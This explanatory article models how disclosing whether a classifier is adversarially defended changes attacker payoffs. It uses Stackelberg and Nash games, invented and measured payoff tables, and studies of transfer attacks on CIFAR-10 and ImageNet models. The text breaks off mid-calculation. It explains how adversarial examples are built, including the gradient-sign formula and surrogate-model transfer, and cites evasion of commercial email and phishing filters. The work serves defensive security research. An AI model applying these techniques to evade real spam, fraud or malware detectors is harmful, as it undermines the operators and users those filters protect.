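# When revealing information about a machine-learning model hurts its security: Stackelberg and Nash models of attacker and defender

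## What can a defender reveal about a model, and how does a game represent it?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. An email provider that filters spam with a learned model, or a bank that screens payments with one, faces people who want the model to make mistakes. Customers, regulators and researchers want to know how the model works, but attackers can also read whatever the operator discloses. Game theory can measure the effect of disclosure as the difference between how well the attacker does when it knows what the defender chose and how well it does when it must act without knowing.

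The attacker and defender play a Nash game, named after the mathematician John Nash, when neither sees the other's choice before acting. They play a Stackelberg game when the defender commits first and the attacker sees that commitment before acting. This game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described leaders and followers among competing firms in 1934. The harm from disclosure is the attacker's expected payoff in the Stackelberg game minus its expected payoff in the Nash game.

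### Adversarial examples and defended models

Most of this work studies an attack called the adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it while a person sees nothing wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. With changes that were hard to see, they got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the day, to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Researchers had found similar weaknesses in spam filters by 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST.

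"Slightly" needs a definition, because an attacker who could change the whole picture at will could fool anyone. A digital image is a grid of numbers, usually from 0 to 255, and the usual rule limits how much the attacker may change each number. If δ is the perturbation (the list of changes) and ε is the limit, the attacker must keep |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every number i. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, it is often 4/255.

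It may seem odd that so little is enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that starts from the simplest kind of model, one that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Nudge every input by ε in whichever direction its weight favours, and the total shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. The cap holds ε down, but n can be large: a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Neural networks, they argued, behave enough like this simple model for the same trick to work. Their recipe was

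δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the error measure that training tries to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which each pixel should move to make the error worse. Computing it exactly takes the parameters θ, and most attackers do not have those.

The cap is a research convention that attackers outside the laboratory ignore when they can. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation.

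A defended model is one that its owner has trained or modified to resist adversarial examples. The standard method is adversarial training, which adds newly generated, correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, the network's error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A defended model can still be vulnerable, though. Vassilev and colleagues list one group that bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that bypassed thirteen defences.

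Defending a model usually also lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares defended models with the best undefended ones, reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, 5.9 percentage points below the best undefended model. Under attack at 8/255, it classifies 75.28% correctly, so its error under attack is 24.72%, which includes images it would have got wrong without an attack.

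### What the attacker can reach

Attackers differ in how much of the target model (the one the defender runs) they can access. An attacker with the full parameters can compute the gradient directly. Researchers call this a white-box attack and study it partly as a worst case.

An attacker who can only query the model sends inputs and sees the outputs, which may include confidence scores or only a label. The attacker estimates a good perturbation by trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

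The third kind of attacker has neither, so it prepares its perturbations on its own surrogate model and submits them to the target, hoping they also work there. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines transferability as the ability of examples made on the surrogate to fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that perturbations transfer, though they were much less effective on the second network. Perturbations built on a small digit-reading network caused 100% error on that network but only 6.6% on a somewhat larger one of the same design. Those built on the larger network caused 20.3% error on the smaller one. Stronger random noise caused no errors on either.

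These levels overlap. Some attackers train the surrogate on the target's answers to earlier queries, which improves an attack that later looks blind. Researchers used such a surrogate to evade the email protection of the security firm Proofpoint. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning pipelines, therefore records the number of interactions separately from what the attacker knows. An attacker with a single try against the malware scanner on someone else's machine is in a different position from one who can keep probing.

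Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that a defender should worry most about an attacker who has only a surrogate model. They reason that owners guard their parameters and that limiting the rate of queries deals with most other attackers, whereas a transferable attack contacts the target only to deliver its payload. This is reasonable for a model behind a commercial interface, but not for one whose parameters anyone can download. A rate limit also has to be fairly strict to stop an attack that needs a few hundred queries.

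### A payoff table, solved twice

Suppose a defender can run an undefended or a defended target, and an attacker without access to the target can prepare its attack on an undefended or a defended surrogate. The payoff table below lists the outcome of each pair of choices. Its numbers are invented and give the target's error under attack, in per cent, which is the attacker's payoff.

| | Target undefended | Target defended |
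|---|---|---|
| **Surrogate undefended** | 60 | 20 |
| **Surrogate defended** | 25 | 35 |

The game is zero-sum, so each point of error the attacker gains is a point the defender loses. (If the defender's payoff is counted as accuracy, the two payoffs add up to 100 instead of zero, but the analysis is the same.) A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Here the attacker's best response is to match the defender, using an undefended surrogate against an undefended target and a defended surrogate against a defended target.

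A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. This game has no such pair in pure strategies, where each side makes one fixed choice. When both models are undefended, the error is 60%, so the defender would add its defence to reduce the error to 20%. The attacker would then switch to a defended surrogate, raising the error to 35%. The defender would respond by dropping its defence, which lowers the error to 25%, and the attacker would switch back to an undefended surrogate, returning the error to 60%.

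The way out is a mixed strategy, in which a player picks at random with set odds. Let the defender run the undefended model with probability q. The attacker then expects

- 60q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 40q with an undefended surrogate, and
- 25q + 35(1 − q) = 35 − 10q with a defended one.

At q = 0.3, the two surrogates give the attacker the same expected payoff, 32. At any other q, one of them would give the attacker more, so the defender can do no better. By the same calculation, the attacker uses the undefended surrogate 20% of the time, which keeps the error at 32% whatever the defender does. These two mixed strategies form the Nash equilibrium.

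We can solve the Stackelberg game by working backwards, assuming the defender must choose one model and the attacker learns which. The attacker then matches that model, getting 60 if it is undefended and 35 if it is defended. The defender can foresee both replies, so it picks the defended model and accepts 35. In general, a Stackelberg equilibrium consists of a rule that gives the follower's best response to every possible commitment, and the commitment that is best for the leader given that rule. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, add the usual convention that a follower with two equally good replies picks the one the leader prefers.

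In this table, disclosure hurts the defender by 35 − 32 = 3 percentage points because the attacker's best reply changes with the defender's choice. That is not always true of measured results. Goodfellow and colleagues measured all four pairings on their digit networks. Examples made on the original network caused 89.4% error on that network and 19.6% on the adversarially trained one; examples made on the adversarially trained network caused 40.9% and 17.9%. The original network is the better source against either target, so an attacker would gain nothing from learning that the target was defended. Two of the four figures come from attacking a model with its own parameters, so the table does not measure surrogate attacks alone. Fenaux and colleagues, working with newer attacks and many more models, found that matching the defender's choice does help the attacker on average.

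### What the attacker has seen

Timing distinguishes a Nash game from a Stackelberg game only through what it lets a player observe, though most textbooks call the first simultaneous and the second sequential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns, one of which commits months before the other. If neither knows the other's decision when it makes its own, the game is still simultaneous. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, prefer the term "prior commitment", meaning that each player commits before it knows the other's move.

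A defender nearly always trains its model long before an attack, but that alone does not make it a Stackelberg leader. Fenaux and colleagues choose the game according to the attacker's access. An attacker with the parameters or with query access can respond to the target it faces, so they model it as a Stackelberg follower. An attacker with only a surrogate must choose its attack without observing the target, so they model it as playing a Nash game. They represent an announcement that the target is defended by making this attacker a follower with respect to that one fact, although it still cannot see the parameters.

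The leader-follower structure came to machine learning from physical security. In the 2016 conference abstract *Adversarial AI*, Vorobeychik treats the order of moves as the part of security games worth applying elsewhere. The defender allocates its protection first, and the attacker then responds with an optimal attack. Korzhyk and colleagues, who studied airport patrols and air marshals, were more cautious about assuming this order. Watching a target takes time and money, and some precautions, such as undercover officers, are hard to observe, so an attacker may act without watching first.

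Korzhyk and colleagues also point out that players need different information in the two games. A Stackelberg follower only has to see the leader's strategy and know its own payoffs, while the leader has to know the follower's payoffs to predict its reply. In a Nash game, the attacker can't see the defender's strategy and has to infer it from the defender's payoffs. They think this requirement is much harder to justify in practice.

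### Choices, odds and private facts

Revealing information about a model can mean at least three things. A defender can disclose its choice, which is the option it is using. It can disclose its odds, which are how often it uses each option, while keeping the result of the draw secret. Or it can disclose a private fact about its own situation, such as its budget, from which the attacker may infer something about the rest.

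Someone who watches the roads into an airport for a month can learn how often the police set up a checkpoint on each road and still not know where tomorrow's will be. Similarly, in the security games that Korzhyk and colleagues analyse, the attacker observes the probabilities of the defender's possible choices but not the choice itself.

In the invented table, a defender that runs the undefended model 30% of the time and publishes that figure still limits the attacker's expected payoff to 32, because both surrogates then do equally well. The minimax theorem implies that publishing the optimal probabilities does the defender no harm in any finite two-player zero-sum game. If the result of each draw also leaks, the attacker can choose the matching surrogate every time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 35 = 42.5. The defender would have done better to plan for the leak and always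 defend, which would have limited the attacker to 35.

Revealing a private fact, such as a budget, affects security less directly. Suppose that 30% of defenders cannot afford a defended model, that all the others run one, and that an attacker cannot tell the two groups apart. The attacker then sees any given target as undefended with probability 0.3 and expects to gain 32, just as if each defender had chosen its model at random with those odds. If every defender publishes its budget, the poor ones lose 60, while the rich ones can go back to randomising in secret and lose 32. The average loss rises to 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 32 = 40.4, even though no rich defender has revealed which model it runs.

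Game theorists call such a private fact a player's type. They usually model it with a signaling game, in which a sender who knows its own type takes a visible action, and a receiver uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the type before responding. The action may be misleading. Pawlick and colleagues describe a model of a network whose owner can disguise decoy machines as real ones and real machines as decoys. In that model, the owner never gains by letting the attacker distinguish real machines from decoys with certainty, but in some equilibria the owner benefits from revealing part of the truth.

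## What does a defender gain or lose by committing first?

In the invented payoff table, the defender lost nothing by publishing its odds of running each model, but lost 3 percentage points by revealing which model it was running. Publishing the odds is harmless here because of John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. The loss from revealing the model depends on the numbers in the table, and a short formula gives it when each side has two options. If the attacker's gain doesn't exactly equal the defender's loss, committing first can help the defender.

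### Odds and choices in a zero-sum game

Let Aᵢⱼ be the attacker's payoff when the attacker uses option i and the defender uses option j. If the defender uses each option j with probability yⱼ, the attacker's average payoff from option i is Σⱼ Aᵢⱼyⱼ.

A defender that publishes these probabilities should expect the attacker to pick whichever option has the highest average. The best it can do is choose the odds y that make this highest average as low as possible:

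S = min over y of (max over i of Σⱼ Aᵢⱼyⱼ).

Now suppose that the attacker had to publish its odds x instead and the defender replied. The attacker could guarantee itself

T = max over x of (min over j of Σᵢ xᵢAᵢⱼ).

S is at least as large as T, because the attacker does at least as well when it sees the defender's odds as when it shows its own. S and T are in fact equal, by the minimax theorem, and their common value, v, is called the value of the game.

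If neither side sees the other's odds, the attacker's payoff at a Nash equilibrium must also be v, because the defender could switch to odds that hold every attack to at most v, and the attacker could switch to odds that guarantee at least v. The defender therefore loses nothing by disclosing optimal odds. Conitzer (2016) likewise states in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that, in these games, the odds that are best to commit to are exactly the ones a player uses in a Nash equilibrium.

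The idea of a player revealing the probabilities of its moves goes back to the founding book of game theory. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, recall that von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used an auxiliary game to explain what it means to play a zero-sum game well. One player first chooses the probabilities of its moves, and the other replies knowing those probabilities but not which move was drawn.

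A defender that must reveal its actual choice has fewer options. It can only pick the single j for which the attacker's best reply is least harmful, which gives

P = min over j of (max over i of Aᵢⱼ).

Since a fixed choice is a special case of a mixed strategy, P is never below v, and disclosing the choice raises the defender's loss by P − v. In Conitzer's rock-paper-scissors example, a player who announces rock loses the game, but one who announces a plan to play each move with probability one third is no worse off.

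A defender cannot avoid this by drawing at random and then revealing the result. Each possible result gives the attacker at least P, so the average over the draws is also at least P. This is why the defender whose draws leaked in the earlier example would have done better by always defending.

The argument for publishing odds also assumes that the odds are optimal. A defender that has chosen its odds badly can lose by publishing them. Suppose the defender in the invented table runs the undefended model 50% of the time instead of 30%. An attacker that doesn't know this and plays its own equilibrium strategy still gets 32. If the defender publishes the figure, the attacker switches to the undefended surrogate and gets 20 + 40 × 0.5 = 40.

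### The cost with two models

The same calculation works with letters in place of the invented numbers. The table again gives the attacker's payoff.

| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| **Surrogate undefended** | a | b |
| **Surrogate defended** | c | d |

Suppose that a and d are both larger than b and c. The attacker then wants to match the defender's choice and the defender wants to avoid a match, so neither side can settle on one option. If the defender runs the undefended model with probability q, the attacker's two surrogates do equally well when

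aq + b(1 − q) = cq + d(1 − q), which gives q = (d − b)/(a + d − b − c).

Putting this q back into either side gives the value of the game, v = (ad − bc)/(a + d − b − c).

A defender that must reveal its choice loses a if it runs the undefended model and d if it runs the defended one. Provided that d is no larger than a, defending is the better commitment, and the cost of disclosure is

d − v = (d − b)(d − c)/(a + d − b − c).

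With the invented numbers, this is 15 × 10/50 = 3. (If a is smaller than d, the defender should commit to the undefended model, and the numerator becomes (a − b)(a − c).)

The formula is easier to interpret as q(d − c). Here q is the fraction of the time that a defender runs the undefended model if it can keep its choice secret, and d − c is how much lower that model's error is than the defended model's when the attacker uses a defended surrogate. Disclosure takes away this advantage. The resulting loss is always smaller than both d − b and d − c, so it is small if either gap is small. It also shrinks as a, the error of an undefended target against a matching attack, grows. If a were 90% instead of 60%, the defender would run the undefended model less than 19% of the time even in secret, and disclosure would raise its error by only about 1.9 points.

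The defender loses nothing by committing first if a exceeds b but d does not exceed c. The defended model is then at least as good for the defender against either surrogate, so the defender always defends. The attacker can work this out without being told, and both games give it the larger of b and d. For example, if c changes from 25 to 40 in the invented table, the attacker still has a strong reason to match its surrogate to the target. The right surrogate raises its payoff from 40 to 60 against an undefended target and from 20 to 35 against a defended one. But the defender has no reason to run the undefended model, so the attacker gets 35 with or without disclosure.

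Disclosure can hurt the defender only if the attacker's best reply depends on the defender's choice and the defender has a reason to vary that choice. Here, the second condition means that an undefended model must sometimes be safer to run than a defended one. This condition is hard to meet because defended models are meant to make fewer errors under attack. The digit networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested do not meet it, because the adversarially trained network made fewer errors than the original whichever network the adversarial examples came from.

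### When the attacker does not want the exact opposite

An attacker usually has its own costs and aims, so the defender's loss is not simply the attacker's gain. The table below gives a standard example of how commitment can affect the outcome of such a game. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first. Conitzer uses a version with each of the leader's payoffs lowered by one, which doesn't change how either player should play.

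| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If neither player sees the other's choice before moving, the leader plays up, because up gives the leader one point more than down whatever the follower does. The follower can predict this and plays left. Up and left is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the leader 2 points.

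If the leader commits to playing down and the follower sees this, the follower's best reply is to play right, and the leader gets 3. The commitment has to be binding, as Conitzer points out. If the leader only announced that it would play down, it would still gain a point by playing up, so the follower would ignore the announcement and play left.

The leader can do better still by committing to a random choice between up and down. If it plays up with probability p, the follower expects p from left and 1 − p from right, so it plays right as long as p is below one half. The leader then expects 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which is 3.49 at p = 0.49 and approaches 3.5 as p approaches one half. The follower's expected payoff falls to about 0.5, compared with 1 in both the Nash equilibrium and the commitment to down.

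Something similar can happen with models. Suppose that, in the invented table, preparing a defended surrogate takes the attacker effort worth 5 points of error, while the defender still cares only about the error. The attacker now expects 20 + 40q from an undefended surrogate and 30 − 10q from a defended one, and these are equal at q = 0.2.

In the Nash equilibrium, the defender runs the undefended model 20% of the time and the error is 32%, as before. If the defender publishes odds very slightly above 20%, the attacker strictly prefers the undefended surrogate, which takes less work to build, and the error falls to just over 28%. Publishing the odds therefore gains the defender almost 4 percentage points, while the attacker's own payoff hardly changes. Revealing the actual choice still hurts the defender, because an attacker who knows that the defended model is running uses a defended surrogate,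 and the error is then 35%.

A cost that depends only on which model the defender runs, such as the expense of training, does not give the defender anything to gain by committing first. If the attacker received that amount as a bonus, its best replies would stay the same and the game would be zero-sum, so the minimax argument still applies to the defender's payoff. The defender can gain only when the attacker's preferences among its own options are not the exact reverse of the defender's.

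### When commitment to odds is safe

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that the leader has an advantage in any finite two-player game where it can commit to any probabilities over its actions and the follower sees them and replies optimally. The leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous version of the game.

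By committing first, the leader can get at least its payoff from any Nash equilibrium, provided the follower chooses the leader's preferred option among equally good replies. The leader can commit to its strategy from that equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best reply. If the follower switches to another equally good reply, it does so only because the leader prefers it. A different commitment may give the leader a higher payoff.

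The leader's best commitment also gives it at least as high a payoff as any correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each player its own, and neither player gains by disobeying. Conitzer and Korzhyk give a simple proof in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*. The best correlated equilibrium for the leader maximizes its payoff under two sets of constraints, one to make each player obey. Conitzer explains that the best commitment solves the same problem without the leader's constraints, and removing constraints can never lower a maximum.

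The theorem applies only when there are two players and the leader can commit to probabilities over its choices. A leader that can commit only to a single fixed choice can lose by going first, as the defender does in the zero-sum table. Von Stengel and Zamir report that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players, so a defender facing several independent attackers cannot rely on those conclusions.

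Finding the best odds is also fairly easy for a computer. For each possible reply by the follower, Conitzer and Sandholm's 2006 method finds the leader's best odds among those that make that reply optimal. Each step is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, and the leader then picks the best result. In the four-cell example, left is optimal when p is at least one half, and the leader can then get at most 2. Right is optimal when p is at most one half, and the leader can then get 3.5, which is the better result. By contrast, when Conitzer wrote, no one knew an efficient way to find a Nash equilibrium in two-player games in general.

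Leonardos and Melolidakis show that, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs, a fixed choice can be the leader's best commitment only if it and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. If they did not, the leader would prefer some other option against that reply. It could then gain by shifting a tiny probability to that option without changing the follower's reply, so the original commitment would not have been the best. A leader that can do better than every Nash equilibrium must therefore randomise to get the most from its commitment. In the four-cell example, committing to down beats the Nash equilibrium but is not the best commitment.

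They also show that the zero-sum result holds for a somewhat wider class, the weakly unilaterally competitive games. In these games, a change of strategy that raises a player's own payoff never raises the other player's. A leader who commits to a mixed strategy again gets exactly its Nash payoff. In several other generalisations of zero-sum games, the leader's payoff can differ from its Nash payoff.

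### The problem of ties

At p = 0.5 in the four-cell example, the follower is indifferent between left and right, but the leader gets 3.5 if the follower plays right and only 1.5 if it plays left. The usual convention settles such ties in the leader's favour, and game theorists call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Without this assumption the leader has no best commitment, because it can improve on any p below 0.5 by moving slightly closer to 0.5, but at exactly 0.5 the follower may play left and leave it with 1.5.

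There is a good argument that it is harmless to assume the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) showed that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single number in generic games (roughly, games without coincidences in the payoffs). In these games, the leader can give up an arbitrarily small amount of payoff to make the follower strictly prefer the reply the leader wants. The follower then only has to judge its own interests correctly.

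Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, show that this argument supports the leader's theoretical payoff better than it supports the strategy meant to achieve it. They call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another equally good reply that would leave the leader worse off. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment, which is stable if it is a fixed choice and unstable if it is a mixed strategy.

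The leader's probabilities that make a given follower reply optimal form a region with flat sides. The leader's payoff changes linearly across that region, so it is highest at a corner. Unless the leader plays one action with certainty at that corner, the corner lies on the border with another region, where the follower is indifferent between two replies. The leader would be indifferent between them only by coincidence.

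The loss from a bad tie is usually not trivial either. When the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and a bad tie lowers the leader's payoff by at most Δ is at most CΔ/W, where C depends only on the number of options each side has.

In a zero-sum game, how the attacker breaks ties doesn't affect the defender's payoff, because two attacks that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. If the game is only nearly zero-sum, with the defender's payoff always within η of the attacker's loss, the attacker's choice between tied attacks can change the defender's payoff by at most 2η.

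Against the attacker with a 5-point penalty for a defended surrogate, a defender that publishes odds of exactly 20% will see an error of 28% or 33%, depending on how the attacker breaks the tie. At 21%, the attacker should choose the undefended surrogate, which causes an error of 28.4%. Choosing the defended surrogate instead would lower the attacker's payoff by only half a point but raise the error to 32.9%.

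The attacker would lose the full 5 points from that mistake only if the defender raised its odds to 30%. The error would then be 32% with either surrogate, so the defender would gain nothing from publishing. To benefit from disclosure, the defender therefore has to trust the attacker to estimate small differences in payoff correctly and respond to them.

Other researchers doubt that an attacker with several equally good replies will choose the one that is best for the defender. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games*, which studies games with many followers, describes such favourable tie-breaking as unlikely in real applications and also analyses followers who break ties against the leader. Bulinski and colleagues recommend planning for an attacker that breaks ties in the way that is worst for the defender, or for one that may choose any reply close to its best.

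### Security games, where the same odds often serve for both

A defender may not know whether the attacker will see its odds. If the best odds differ between the Stackelberg and Nash games, the defender has to guess which game it is playing. Korzhyk and colleagues asked when a defender can avoid this problem in security games, where it spreads limited resources over several targets and an attacker picks one. The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether the defender has covered it. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the two sides may value the targets differently.

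Every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is provably also a Nash strategy if the attacker hits only one target and any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any smaller part of that group. The defender can then use its Stackelberg strategy whether or not the attacker is watching. If there are several Nash equilibria, the defender doesn't need to know which one the attacker has in mind, because any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

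The first step of the proof is that a defender's Nash strategies in these games are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff, as if the game were zero-sum. The second step is by contradiction. If a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than this minimum, the defender could increase the cover on all the attacker's favourite targets without changing which targets those were. The defender would then do better whichever one the attacker hit, so the original strategy could not have been optimal. This adjustment may require leaving out some targets in a group, which is why the second condition matters.

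The attacker's expected payoff is therefore the same in both games, so disclosing the odds gives the attacker no advantage, even though the game need not be zero-sum. The defender may still gain, because an attacker that has seen the odds may choose a target that matters less to the defender. The example with the costly surrogate has this structure if each surrogate counts as a target and the defender covers it by running the other model. In that example, the best odds were 20% in both games, apart from the tiny shift needed to break the tie, and disclosure changed only the attacker's response.

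The checkpoints at Los Angeles airport satisfy both conditions, since each resource covers one place. Air marshals do not, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back and cannot easily cover only one of the two flights. Korzhyk and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example in which a single resource must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker never wants to hit 3 or 4, and the defender would much rather the attacker hit target 1 than target 2.

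| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender's payoff if covered / uncovered** | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 |
| **Attacker's payoff if covered / uncovered** | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 |

If the attacker cannot see the odds, the defender has no reason to protect targets that no one will attack, so it always covers targets 1 and 2. The attacker then attacks target 2, which gives the defender −2 and the attacker 3. If the attacker can see the odds, the defender does better by covering 1 and 2 only half the time. This makes target 1 as attractive as target 2, and if the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour, the defender gets 9.5 and the attacker 3.5. Both sides therefore gain from disclosure, so the attacker's gain does not measure the harm to the defender here, as it would in a zero-sum game.

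Korzhyk and colleagues measured how often a defender's Stackelberg strategy is not also a Nash strategy, using 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With one attack and resources that each covered a group of two or three targets, this happened in fewer than 6% of the games, and the share fell to zero as they added more possible groups. With two or three simultaneous attacks, it happened much more often, even when each resource covered a single target.

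Deterrence explains many of these failures. In another of their examples, the attacker hits two of three targets and the defender can cover one. An attack on target 1 takes 11 points from the defender if the target is uncovered and 10 if it is covered. An attack on either of the others takes 3 points if that target is uncovered and none if it is covered.

When the attacker cannot see the odds, covering target 1 cannot deter the attacker and would save the defender only one point. The defender therefore splits its cover between the other two targets, the attacker always hits target 1, and the defender loses 12.5 on average. When the attacker can see the odds, the defender covers target 1 two-thirds of the time, which is just enough to divert both attacks to the other targets and cuts its average loss to 5. Disclosure therefore helps the defender in this case, and it lowers the attacker's expected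 payoff from 4 to about 3.3.

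## What did disclosure cost when it was measured on image classifiers?

In the invented payoff table, revealing whether the model was defended left the defender 3 percentage points worse off. Fenaux and colleagues filled in tables of the same form with measurements from real image classifiers to test whether a defender is hurt by revealing only that its model is defended, not its parameters, design or type of defence. They released the study in November 2025 and presented a short version in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. In most of their tables, disclosure hurt the defender, but never by much more than one percentage point.

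### Nine attacks on 181 models

Fenaux and colleagues collected 92 undefended and 89 defended models that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The defended models came from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard and library. The study used RobustBench's perturbation limits, which are the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to make the model misclassify. AutoAttack normally has full access to the model. Croce and colleagues admit only models that always give the same answer to the same image, because randomness can defeat the standard attacks without making a model much safer. None of the defended models in the study therefore use randomness.

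All nine attacks are transferable. One is AutoAttack, run against the surrogate. Several others refine the gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues. VNI-FGSM, for example, takes many small steps instead of one. At each step it combines the current gradient with earlier ones and corrects it using the average gradient at nearby points, which makes the perturbation less specific to one surrogate. Admix mixes other photographs into the image while computing gradients. LGV first trains the surrogate further, with unusually large adjustments. The remaining five are BIA, CDTP, OPS, PGN and SSAH.

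Fenaux and colleagues measured the payoff as the target's error under attack, averaged over the target models of each kind. They used the whole CIFAR-10 test set and the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses.

In the team's tests, an attacker using a defended surrogate gained little by choosing the most robust one. The team compared the defended models with the worst, median and best accuracy under white-box AutoAttack. Against defended CIFAR-10 targets, these surrogates caused average errors of 19.4%, 21.3% and 20.6% respectively. On ImageNet, the figures were 31.8%, 32.6% and 32.7%.

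Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether a surrogate's robustness affects how well its perturbations work against defended models. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, divided the ranking into ten equal bands and drew one model at random from each. They then used each of these ten models as a surrogate against all the other defended models. For every attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the success of its perturbations was between −0.5 and 0.5. They concluded that robustness is not a significant factor and used the median model as the defended surrogate in their games. The most robust surrogate is clearly not always the best one, but ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

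### Does the attacker gain by matching?

The table gives the error in per cent, averaged over the nine attacks and, in the last row, over the three defended surrogates.

| | CIFAR-10, target undefended | CIFAR-10, target defended | ImageNet, target undefended | ImageNet, target defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | 6.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| **Surrogate undefended** | 77.4 | 14.8 | 57.4 | 30.0 |
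| **Surrogate defended** | 25.3 | 20.4 | 31.3 | 32.3 |

On average, the attacker does better by matching the defender's choice, but the gain is much larger against undefended models. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, the matching surrogate adds 71 percentage points to the ordinary error, compared with 19 for the other surrogate. Against defended models, the matching surrogate adds 8.1 points instead of 2.5, and the models still classify about four in five pictures correctly.

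Two of the attacks, BIA and SSAH, depart from the average. They are the weakest, and they do slightly better against defended ImageNet models when they start from an undefended surrogate. LGV is also unusual, because from the median defended surrogate it causes 91.9% error on undefended CIFAR-10 models, while no other attack reaches 30%. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that LGV's extra training wears away the surrogate's defence, leaving the attacker with something close to an undefended surrogate.

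In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) had already found on ImageNet, at the same limit of 4/255, that attacks changed the model's answer more often when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. Undefended surrogates succeeded 35 percentage points more often on average than defended ones against an undefended target, and defended surrogates did better by 6.4 points against defended targets. LGV was again an exception, and they offered the same explanation. Some of their attacks also query the target, so the averages don't measure transfer alone.

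To explain why matching works, they also compared the direction in which each model's error rises fastest for 1,000 pictures. The directions for defended targets were closer to those for defended surrogates than to those for undefended ones, even when the two models had very different designs and sizes. Perturbations made on a defended surrogate are therefore more likely to raise a defended target's error.

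The pattern can differ at a larger perturbation limit. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 model designs and tested a selection of them on ImageNet pictures with a limit of 16/255, four times the usual one. Attacks built on defended surrogates caused 87% error on defended targets and 73% on undefended ones. Attacks built on undefended surrogates caused 52% and 67%, respectively.

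Given those numbers, an attacker should use a defended surrogate whether or not the target is defended, so learning that the target is defended doesn't help. Awad and colleagues also used a different attack and a less computationally demanding form of adversarial training, so the larger limit may not fully explain their result. Still, the result means that the gain from matching the surrogate to the target depends on the attack, the models and the limit, so a defender can't assume it.

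### Solving the game for one attack

Fenaux and colleagues turn the measurements into what they call the Surrogate game, in which each side has the same two options as in the invented table and the attack stays fixed. With VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the attacker's payoffs are:

| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| **Surrogate undefended** | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| **Surrogate defended** | 34.84 | 36.41 |

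As in the invented table, the attacker wants to match the defender's choice and the defender wants to avoid a match, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

Let q again be the probability that the defender runs an undefended model. The attacker expects

- 30.01 + 28.15q with an undefended surrogate, and
- 36.41 − 1.57q with a defended one.

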